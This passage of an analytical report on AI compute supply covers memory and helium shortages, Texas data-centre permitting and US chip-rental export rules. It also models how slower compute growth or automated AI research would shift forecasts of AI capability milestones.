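and reaches 80% in late 2030. If the world's stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, the share reaches 80% at the end of 2028. A fairly small difference in the world's growth rate thus changes by almost two years the point at which the leading developers have to slow down to the pace of the chip industry. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum analysis, also expects slower growth from about the earlier date.

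To keep computing power growing fourfold beyond that point, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. It is also uncertain whether investors would pay for it.

### Memory, packaging and power in late 2026

Memory is the input in shortest supply. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. In July the chief executive of SK Hynix said that 2027 would be the worst year and that the shortage would last until at least 2030 (Roach, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*, 2026). The company repeated the 2030 date in October, when it announced record quarterly revenue of $78.3 billion (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). SK Hynix has an interest in predicting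 a long shortage, because customers who expect one have a reason to sign long contracts at high prices.

But other evidence also suggests that memory will remain scarce. Micron expects supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. The same article cites a JP Morgan forecast that prices of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, will have risen 400% between 2024 and the end of 2026. HBM is a type of DRAM made from the same supply of wafers, so making more HBM leaves fewer wafers for ordinary DRAM, and vice versa. Samsung has already sold all the HBM it can make in 2027, and DonanımHaber's *Samsung'un bellek üretim kapasitesi 2029'a kadar doldu* reports an estimate that the big memory makers can meet only 60–70% of demand.

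The shortage of chip packaging has eased. The research firm TrendForce projects that TSMC will reach 120,000 to 140,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026, and that its shortfall will narrow from about 20% to about 10% over the year (TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*). Customers still don't get their accelerators much sooner, because memory supply is now the bottleneck.

Electricity is more of a local problem. In Texas, companies have asked to connect 474 gigawatts of large new loads to the main grid, more than five times its record demand. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres seeking a connection (Cobler, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, 2026). He paused new connections until the audit was complete, and the grid operator, ERCOT, delayed Batch Zero, its review of large connection requests (Walton, *Facing an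 estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, 2026). On 21 September, Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres, with no fixed end date (Mondaq, *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting*).

The regulator resumed its reviews on 16 November, eight weeks after that order. By then Abbott had unexpectedly lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators pass new laws (La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). She takes office on 19 January. The November decision covers environmental permits, while ERCOT's findings on the grid are due on 10 December. Anyone forecasting Texan data-centre capacity in the spring of 2026 would have had to foresee an order from a governor who had welcomed the industry, its partial reversal and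 his defeat.

The pause probably held up far less than 474 gigawatts. The state's chief utility regulator expects that much of that load will never come, and a recent state law makes applicants disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, adds that the projects under construction tend to have their own power supply. Chevron, for example, is building a gas plant for Microsoft with no connection to the grid. Developers who do this avoid the queue, but they still have to wait for the plant and its permits.

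### Customers and researchers share the chips

AI developers use the same chips for research and for serving users, so more chips do not always mean faster research. Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and serving users each take about a third of the electricity that AI uses. If a developer triples its compute in a year while the share for serving users rises from a third to a half, its compute for training and experiments grows only 2.25-fold.

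In 2026 Google DeepMind's Hassabis told CNBC that a few suppliers of key components had become a "choke point" for AI. He said that demand for Google's Gemini models far exceeded what it could serve, and that the shortage was constraining deployment "for sure". It was also constraining research "a little bit", he said, because researchers need many chips to test an idea at a scale large enough to show whether it works (Financial Express' *Supply chain issues ‘a choke point’ for AI development*). Google designs its own chips and has long-standing suppliers, so developers who buy everything from others may be more constrained.

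Competition from customers for computing power could get worse. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them on a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold. Both figures are rough, and the demand figure relies on indirect evidence such as Google's traffic. Chips are also getting better at this work. Epoch AI later estimated that capacity for serving AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Even so, supply grew less than half as fast as demand, and a developer that turns customers away loses revenue that would have paid for its next chips.

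### Why bottlenecks are hard to forecast

A shortage raises prices, and high prices pay for new factories, but the factories open years later. Memory makers stopped building factories in 2023 because they were losing money. When demand from AI rose sharply, they lacked the factory space to make more memory. Now they are expanding, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its lithography machines. Micron expects the first wafers from a new factory in Idaho in mid-2027. A $13 billion SK Hynix plant will not start until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*.

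*Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) warns that the shortage could turn into a glut if demand falls short of expectations by the time these plants open. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans calls the current shortage transitory, since a trillion dollars or more of spending on data centres is on its way and models are quickly becoming cheaper to run. He may well be right over a decade, but a shortage that lasts until 2030 would still matter to someone forecasting AGI in 2029 or 2030.

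The packaging limit that many people feared has largely eased. In late 2024 the four big designers were taking nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output. Epoch AI's analysts had warned that year that packaging was hard to expand quickly, because new plants need complex equipment from many vendors and specially trained staff. TSMC planned to raise capacity by 60% a year through 2026, from about 34,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 87,000 two years later. It is now heading for 120,000 or more.

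Memory supply remained a constraint. The same analysts had expected supplies of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging to grow at similar rates, but packaging supply grew faster, while each new accelerator needed more memory. Although US export controls had shut Chinese buyers out of the market, American designers used nearly all the HBM supply in the second half of 2025. By the end of that year, memory made up 63% of what the four designers spent on chip components, up from 52% in early 2024 (Epoch AI).

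By May 2026 the price of renting an AI chip for an hour had risen about 30% since the start of the year, though some forecasters had earlier ruled out a shortage of computing power. BCG Henderson Institute's *Computing Power Lessons* (2024) examined whether demand from AI would outrun supply, using optimistic projections of demand and what the team considered realistic limits on supply. *Will genAI cause a compute crunch?*, a summary by Exponential View, one of the partners in the research, called fears of a shortage "not grounded in reality".

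The next limit may be the supply of logic dies or electricity. Nvidia's Rubin chips will use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and Epoch AI expects AI to take a growing share of the most advanced wafers, which would make it harder to get more logic dies by outbidding phone makers. The 2024 analysis predicted that electricity would be the first limit, but packaging and memory have so far limited the world's supply of AI compute more. Electricity could still become the main limit before 2030, especially if memory makers expand fast enough to fill the data centres with chips.

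## How slower growth in computing power delays AI progress

The more AI progress relies on compute, the longer a shortage of chips or electricity would delay AGI. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the delay on the assumption that compute, not the supply of researchers, limits the search for better algorithms. On that assumption, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of METR's time horizon. But if AI systems can do the research without many extra chips, progress could speed up even while compute growth slows.

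### From compute growth to horizon growth

Compute enters the model twice. Training compute makes a model more capable directly, and compute for experiments helps researchers find better algorithms. In the first equation, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the level of algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

The product A × C is effective compute. The second equation gives the speed of algorithmic progress:

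dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that developers spend on experiments. The exponent λ determines how much extra experiments help, and β how much harder improvements are to find as algorithms get better. Human researchers don't appear in the equation at all. If E stopped growing, the growth rate of A would fall towards zero. If E grows steadily, A settles into steady growth too:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

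Whitfill and colleagues then use the fact that horizons and compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. In their model this can happen only if F is a power law, so that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. If the exponent of that power law is γ, and experiments and training keep constant shares of the total, the result is

growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

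They estimate γ at about 0.45, so doubling training compute with unchanged algorithms lengthens the horizon by about 37%. Better algorithms account for the rest of the growth, but in this model they also depend on compute.

Suppose compute has been growing fourfold a year and slows to twofold. It then doubles every twelve months instead of every six, so the horizon's doubling time also doubles, say from 131 days to 262. Growing from the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6 to a horizon of one working year requires 7.4 doublings, which would then take 5.3 years instead of 2.7.

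Adding human researchers to the second equation changes the result little. In a variant where labour has two-thirds of the weight in research and staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The number of human researchers grows too slowly to make up for the missing compute. The number of AI systems doing research could grow much faster, but they are not included in this variant.

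### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues could test the first equation. If several models share the same algorithms and differ only in training compute, plotting their horizons against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 are suitable for this test because each company trained several sizes of model in much the same way. The researchers recorded the Llama models' horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores.

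This gave 30 data points, covering about four orders of magnitude of training compute. Each combination of family and benchmark had its own starting level, but all shared one slope. That slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation (R² of 0.906). The trend levelled off for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which isn't the best use of compute for a very large model. Replacing the actual compute with the minimum needed to reach the same training result raised the R² to 0.949.

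The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. The points come from only two families, and other models of AI progress also predict a straight line. More importantly, the test concerns only the first equation. Algorithms are the same within each family, so the results can't show whether finding better ones takes more compute or more labour.

Even after the adjustment, the line bends down slightly. A curve that allows for the bend fits a little better and predicts much longer delays, because it implies that developers need more compute for each further gain. The slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues considered delays a one-week horizon by two years with the straight line and by seven years with the curve.

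### Dates from OpenAI's spending plan

The researchers based their forecast on OpenAI's planned compute spending through 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that computation per dollar would keep improving at its past rate and that after 2030 compute would keep growing at the rate planned for 2029–2030. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute would grow at close to its old pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. It would reach 80% reliability on these tasks seven years later than on the old trend.

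Simple arithmetic explains why the higher bar slips further. Suppose horizons grow at the old rate for s years and then at a fraction k of that rate. A milestone that was T years away, with T larger than s, arrives late by

delay = (T − s) × (1/k − 1)

Milestones due before the slowdown arrive on time. If growth in computing power halves, each year between the slowdown and a milestone's original date adds a year of delay. With a halving at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2030 arrives in 2032, and one due in 2032 arrives in 2036. AI reaches any given task length later at 80% reliability than at 50%, so more of the wait falls in the slow period and the delay is longer.

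OpenAI's reported plans for compute have grown since September 2025, which brings the projected dates forward. The dates move further if compute is growing slowly by then. If compute were doubling only every two years, a plan with twice as much compute at every point would bring a milestone forward by two years.

The trend that Whitfill and colleagues compared with the plan is also out of date, because it extends METR's original seven-month doubling time. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, even the slowest of METR's newer rates would bring the horizon to one working month, about 167 hours, by early 2028. A slowdown beginning that year would barely delay the one-month horizon, but it would still delay longer tasks and higher reliability.

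The recent speed-up fits the model poorly. Since 2024, horizons have grown more than twice as fast as their average since 2019. From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's compute grew at nearly the same rate as its horizons, a little over threefold a year. If the two always grew in proportion, compute growth should since have risen to more than tenfold a year, but Epoch AI estimated in November that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year. Something other than the amount of compute has probably helped, perhaps the shift to reinforcement learning or the use of AI in research.

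### Whether labour can replace compute

If AI can do the work of researchers, the supply of research labour could grow enormously without any new chips. The effect on research depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. With compute fixed, extra labour keeps adding to research if σ is above 1, but only up to a limit if σ is below 1.

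Suppose labour and compute start with equal weight and compute stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5, ten times as much labour raises research effort 1.8-fold, and a million times as much raises it only twofold. If σ is 2, the same increases raise research effort 4.3-fold and 250,000-fold.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and they measured how much more compute per employee the companies used in response. In the basic version of their estimate, σ is 2.58, which implies that labour can readily replace compute.

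The second version counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, because experiments may have to grow along with the largest models. If a company's research compute and training compute both increase tenfold, it can run no more of these experiments than before. This version gives an estimate of −0.10 for σ. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

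Neither estimate can settle the dispute. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year. Based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. But by another estimate, 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The fixed ratio is a particular problem for the second version, because it means that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run hardly varies in the data.

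The disagreement depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models, which Josephson calls a key crux in a guest post for Epoch AI. Researchers already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might improve such predictions. But some of the most valuable algorithms, including the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains at high compute and only modest ones at low compute. A small experiment could easily miss such an improvement.

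*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that algorithms for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping once training compute stopped growing. The paper also suggests a more hopeful explanation, that developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to build large models. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have had more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs.

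Evidence from other industries suggests that computing power could be a bottleneck for AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that inputs elsewhere in the economy often depend on each other, and that this should inform expectations about AI research. Epoch AI also said it knew of no good estimate of how strongly inputs to AI research depend on each other.

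### The case for software-only acceleration

Supporters of software-only acceleration start from the number of automated researchers that existing chips could run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one benchmark of AI research, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that they had up to eight hours to complete. If a researcher's day of work takes that many tokens, OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million, while leading AI companies employ only thousands of human researchers. This assumes that automated researchers as good as human experts would need no more computing power than today's models.

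Better algorithms would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. But improvements also get harder to find. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the return to research, which is λ/β in the equation for algorithmic progress, with AI labour replacing experimental compute. Progress accelerates if the return is above 1, because the AI workforce grows fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty, and gradually slows if the return is below 1.

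Central estimates for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. With the average of the underlying values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine take 17 months, and progress is by then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

The estimates are also consistent with no acceleration, since two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, one of them down to 0.38. If the return were 0.8 and improvements got harder at the same rate, the nine doublings would take more than six years. The estimates may also be too high, because they come from years when compute was growing quickly and may count gains that depended on more chips as software gains. But most of them leave out improvements made after pretraining, which could make them too low.

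The 17-month calculation leaves out limits on compute and data, as well as training time, which can be three months or more for a large model. Developers could avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving the same model, but nobody knows how much that would help.

### What the laboratories have measured

The 17 months begin only when AI has fully automated AI research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether partial automation is already enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up without any more human researchers or chips. In their model the condition is

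return to research × gain in research effort from more capable AI × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining many benchmarks into one score. A tenfold increase in effective compute has added about 15 points. With a return to research of 1, the condition holds if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9% a point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is 9% a point when compounded over 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain. The researchers think the staff very likely overestimated,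 and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be about 4% a point.

The threshold is uncertain because the return of 1 comes from assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year. If research inputs still only triple, the threshold would drop to about 7%, below the 9% figure. If research inputs have recently grown faster than threefold a year, the threshold would rise. In a research note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say that they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

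Companies' spending can also be used to estimate how much more capable AI adds to research effort. If companies divide their research budgets efficiently, the gain equals the share of the budget they spend on running AI, multiplied by a factor that Cunningham and colleagues put at 0.15 to 0.3. Even with the higher factor, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the 15% threshold. Companies probably spend well under half now, although none publishes its share and the data behind the factor date from 2023.

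The share is rising quickly, though. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the proportion of its research compute going to AI agents for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rising from close to zero in February to roughly $600 in late August. At that rate, a year of 250 working days would cost $150,000.

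Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The amount of code each engineer added per day grew about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, though the number of discoveries did not necessarily grow as much.

In another measurement, which comes closer to research judgement, Anthropic compared the decisions of its AI systems with those of human researchers on AI research problems. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. If this improvement continues, the need for human judgement may not hold research back for long.

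Autonomous agents have been less impressive in experiments. METR compared how much people and AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, for the same money. Each 1% of improvement by people cost roughly $2,500. An agent found its first improvements more cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. The agent's results come from a single run, so they are only suggestive.

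In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches, after which extra hours of picking yield very little. If agents generally work this way, millions of copies of one AI researcher would be far less useful than the same number of people. Progress would then depend on better models that could solve harder problems.

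AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the compute needed to train a model, and AI reduces the compute needed for one of them almost to zero. Total efficiency only doubles, and progress then slows unless AI can improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. To people outside the company, the first months of a growth spurt could look the same as the start of a lasting acceleration.

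The theory is also still incomplete. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI that does more research per chip from AI that can take over more of the tasks only humans can do now. It doesn't address whether experiments need more compute, which it leaves to later research.

### Which assumption moves the date more

A hypothetical case illustrates how both disputes affect the date of AGI. Suppose AI fully automates AI research at the start of 2029, and reaching AGI then requires nine more doublings of software quality. At today's growth in compute, each doubling takes 4.5 months. If compute limits research, the doublings slow in proportion to compute growth. If software-only acceleration occurs at the central estimates, all nine doublings take 17 months in total, regardless of chip supply. The milder slowdown in the table is Edelman and Ho's, in which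 each tenfold increase in compute takes 3.9 years instead of 2.9.

| | Compute growth stays the same | Tenfold increase takes a year longer | Compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limits research | May 2032 | July 2033 | October 2035 |
| Software-only acceleration | June 2030 | June 2030 | June 2030 |

The choice between the two views changes the date by almost two years even if compute growth stays the same, and by about three years in the milder slowdown. That slowdown itself adds only 14 months. Halving compute growth can matter as much as the choice of view, since it adds nearly three and a half years if compute limits research. But it adds nothing if software-only acceleration occurs, so a forecaster needs to judge whether that will happen before a compute forecast is of much use for this period.

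Opinions on the acceleration differ widely. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert estimated a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, while the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent forecasting record) estimated 8%. Both groups answered before the laboratories published most of their measurements of automated research.

Compute matters more before AI automates research, and slower compute growth affects late forecasts far more than early ones. Kokotajlo expects an Automated Coder by mid-2028. If compute growth halved at the start of that year, it would arrive about six months later. For a forecaster who expects the same milestone at the start of 2035, the same slowdown would cause a delay of seven years.

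## Sudden supply disruptions: war, accidents and export controls

A war, an accident or a government order can take only days to cut off a supply that companies spent years building. The effect on AI is often smaller than the first reports suggest, because the chips already in data centres keep working and manufacturers look for other suppliers. In 2026 a war cut off about 30% of the world's helium supply, which chipmakers need, yet there is no sign that they made noticeably fewer chips. In November of that year, a US export rule threatened to delay several Chinese developers but not the leading American ones. Losing Taiwan's chip factories would be far worse than either.

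### What decides the damage

A factory that loses part of its supply can run on its stocks for a while. If it holds enough for w weeks of normal use and loses a share s of its deliveries, the stock covers the gap for

w / s weeks

Six weeks of stock lasts six weeks if deliveries stop, but 20 weeks if they fall by 30%. If deliveries recover before the stock runs out, the factory loses no output.

After that, the damage depends on whether the factory can use a different material, buy the same one elsewhere or outbid other users. An industry that needs only a small part of the world's supply, and earns a great deal from it, can often get all it wants while others go short.

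Losing some of an input also doesn't reduce output as long as another input is still scarcer. In the hypothetical quarter described earlier, when memory limited output, a fire at a die factory could have destroyed 44% of the processor dies without reducing the number of accelerators produced.

How long a disruption lasts depends largely on whether anything needs rebuilding. A shipping route can reopen as soon as the fighting stops. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its chipmaking tools running again within ten hours. If the earthquake had destroyed a factory, replacing it would have taken four to five years.

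### New chips and chips already installed

If chip deliveries halt, developers can still use the chips they already have. Suppose the world's installed compute normally triples in a year, which is close to the 3.3-fold average that Epoch AI estimates for the years since 2022. Growing from 1 unit to 3 takes deliveries of 2 units. If a disruption halves those deliveries, installed compute still doubles.

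At the normal pace it would have doubled in log 2 / log 3 = 0.63 of a year. The disruption has therefore cost 0.37 of a year, or about four and a half months. If deliveries stop completely, installed compute stays at 1 unit and the loss is a full year. For a normal growth factor g and a share s of the year's deliveries lost, the formula is

years lost = 1 − log(1 + (g − 1)(1 − s)) / log g

| Share of a year's deliveries lost | Installed compute after the year | Months lost |
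|---|---|---|
| none | 3.0 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 10.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 12.0 |

Losing part of a year's chip supply causes a delay shorter than that fraction of a year, because the first chips to arrive increase the existing stock by a larger percentage than later ones do.

The delay can shrink afterwards. If chip factories kept expanding while a closed port held up half their shipments, they could still deliver the 6 units planned for the second year. Installed compute would then be 8 units instead of 9, about six weeks behind schedule, and the gap would close once the held-up chips arrived. If the disruption also stopped the factories from expanding, and growth resumed at threefold a year from 2 units, installed compute would stay four and a half months behind schedule.

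Losing installed chips delays a developer more than missing new deliveries. A developer that loses half of its compute overnight falls seven and a half months (0.63 of a year) behind, compared with four and a half months if it misses half of a year's deliveries. War could destroy data centres, and a government can have much the same effect on one company by forbidding others to rent chips to it.

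A year without new chips would not necessarily delay AGI by a full year. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, researchers would keep improving algorithms on existing chips, so AI would reach a given time horizon less than a year late. If the halt lasted several years, the stock of chips would also start to shrink as they wore out.

### The helium shock of 2026

Helium is mostly a by-product of natural gas. In 2025 Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Chipmakers use it to cool silicon wafers and lithography machines, carry reactive chemicals and find leaks in vacuum chambers. Another unreactive gas such as neon might cost 10,000 times as much, the physicist Moses Chan said in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Helium is also hard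 to stockpile, because the liquid slowly warms, boils and escapes.

When war with Iran broke out in February 2026, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz trapped Qatar's helium in the Persian Gulf. The first strikes on Ras Laffan, the Qatari gas complex that produces the helium, came on 28 February, according to Tom's Hardware. Two days later the state company QatarEnergy stopped production there. Missiles hit the complex again on 18 and 19 March, and QatarEnergy expected repairs to take up to five years, according to its statement in KeyFacts Energy's *QatarEnergy Update Following the Missile Attacks on Ras Laffan Industrial City* (2026). Reuters' *Iran Attack Wipes Out 17% of Qatar's LNG Capacity* (2026) reports that the strikes knocked out 17% of the country's capacity to export liquefied natural gas.

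The five years applied to only a small part of the missing helium. QatarEnergy put the cut in its yearly helium exports at 14%, which is less than 5% of world supply. The rest of the lost 30% of world supply could return as soon as the plant restarted and ships could pass through the strait. That might have taken weeks, but the war was still going on in October.

In March the outlook for chipmakers was alarming. One consultant estimated that they could store about six weeks' worth of helium, and about 200 of the special containers that carry it were stuck near the strait. Russia's Amur plant, which was meant to supply up to a quarter of world demand, was running far below capacity after explosions, technical faults and sanctions. South Korea had bought 65% of its imported helium from Qatar in 2025. Taiwan was even more exposed. Qatar supplied nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, which include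 helium, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*).

If other suppliers had sent no more helium than before, a six-week stock would have lasted about seven weeks in Taiwan and nine in South Korea, according to the formula for stocks. Chip factories would then have started to run short between mid-April and early May. Tom's Hardware warned that the loss was weeks away from affecting factories, but also cited an estimate that TSMC had enough helium for several months.

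On 16 April TSMC's finance chief said it had several suppliers and a safety stock, and expected no effect in the near term (AFP's *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (2026)). Ten weeks into the disruption, TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production. At the end of July, chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruptions (Wang's *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (2026)). In November a chemistry professor who follows the shortage told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant.

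Chipmakers escaped the shortage because other users received less helium instead. CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling* reports that the chip industry uses a fifth of the world's helium, so the 70% that remained was still three and a half times what the industry needed. Suppliers also tend to serve chipmakers first. A University of Chicago laboratory was offered half the helium it had used the year before, and its staff had to consider which of their magnetic resonance machines to give up.

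Chipmakers could also afford to pay more. Helium spot prices tripled, but TSMC was keeping about two-thirds of its revenue after production costs, according to figures in *TSMC ups revenue guidance and capex buoyed by multiyear AI megatrend* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). American helium exports rose by 70%. By mid-July the United States had become the main source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). The change came just in time, because China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*).

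Most of the evidence that output held up comes from analysts and chipmakers, and chipmakers have reasons to reassure their customers. TSMC's revenue from January to March was 41% higher than a year earlier, but most of that quarter came before factories could have run short, and revenue can rise while output falls if prices go up. Epoch AI's chip-sales estimates are too noisy to rule out a small drop in output. But a 30% drop would have been hard to miss, and even one lasting a year would have set installed compute back by only 2.4 months.

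The people who raised the alarm were right about the helium supply. A third of it disappeared, prices soared, and the strait stayed closed for months. But they wrongly assumed that chip factories would lose a third of their helium too and could not switch suppliers quickly enough. Readers of such a warning can check who else uses the material and whether the chip industry can outbid those users.

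A second shock could do more harm because much of the slack in the helium supply is gone. Before the war, Asian chipmakers had only two qualified sources of helium, Qatar and ExxonMobil in the United States, according to an industry consultant. Most American helium comes from a single facility in Wyoming, and some suppliers are drawing on reserves in underground salt caverns (CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*). The US government sold its own reserve in 2024. In October, one of the three helium suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chipmaker, was rationing its deliveries. Polar's president said the factory would have to shut down if the helium ran out.

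### The US rule on renting chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers responded in part by renting the same chips in data centres abroad, especially in South-East Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). On 16 November 2026 it filed a rule restricting such rentals, and the rule took effect three days later.

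The new controls require a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China or another restricted country. This measure is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* puts the threshold at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is less than 1% of the number in xAI's Colossus, so the rule covers clusters far smaller than those leading developers use.

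According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), buyers cannot avoid the rule by splitting an order between several sites, because linked data centres count together. They also cannot avoid it by using a foreign subsidiary, which counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company.

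The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed, if a data centre starts to use them for a large Chinese customer (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Chinese developers could therefore lose some of the compute they use now, as well as future deliveries. The world as a whole loses much less, because the data centres can rent the same chips to someone else.

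Lawyers had expected some of the rule's provisions but not others, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times reports that the rule followed the brief resignation of Nvidia's chief executive over revelations about his private life, at a time of concern about Chinese access to the company's chips. A forecaster in the spring of 2026 could reasonably have expected tighter controls within a few years, but would have had little basis for predicting the month.

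#### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

Z.ai, a Beijing developer also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. It missed that date, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule did not cause the original delay, which the same person attributed partly to American companies' success in blocking distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers.

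Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, has more to lose from the rule because it rents its computing power and prefers providers abroad. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. According to a person familiar with its operations, the company expects the usual six months between major releases to become a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. The next model, Kimi K4, might then not appear until about mid-2027.

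These estimates come from people who spoke anonymously, and by early December Moonshot had not suffered the total loss of access it fears. Some operators that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and BIS will decide case by case (VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026)). Moonshot is also looking for computing power in Europe.

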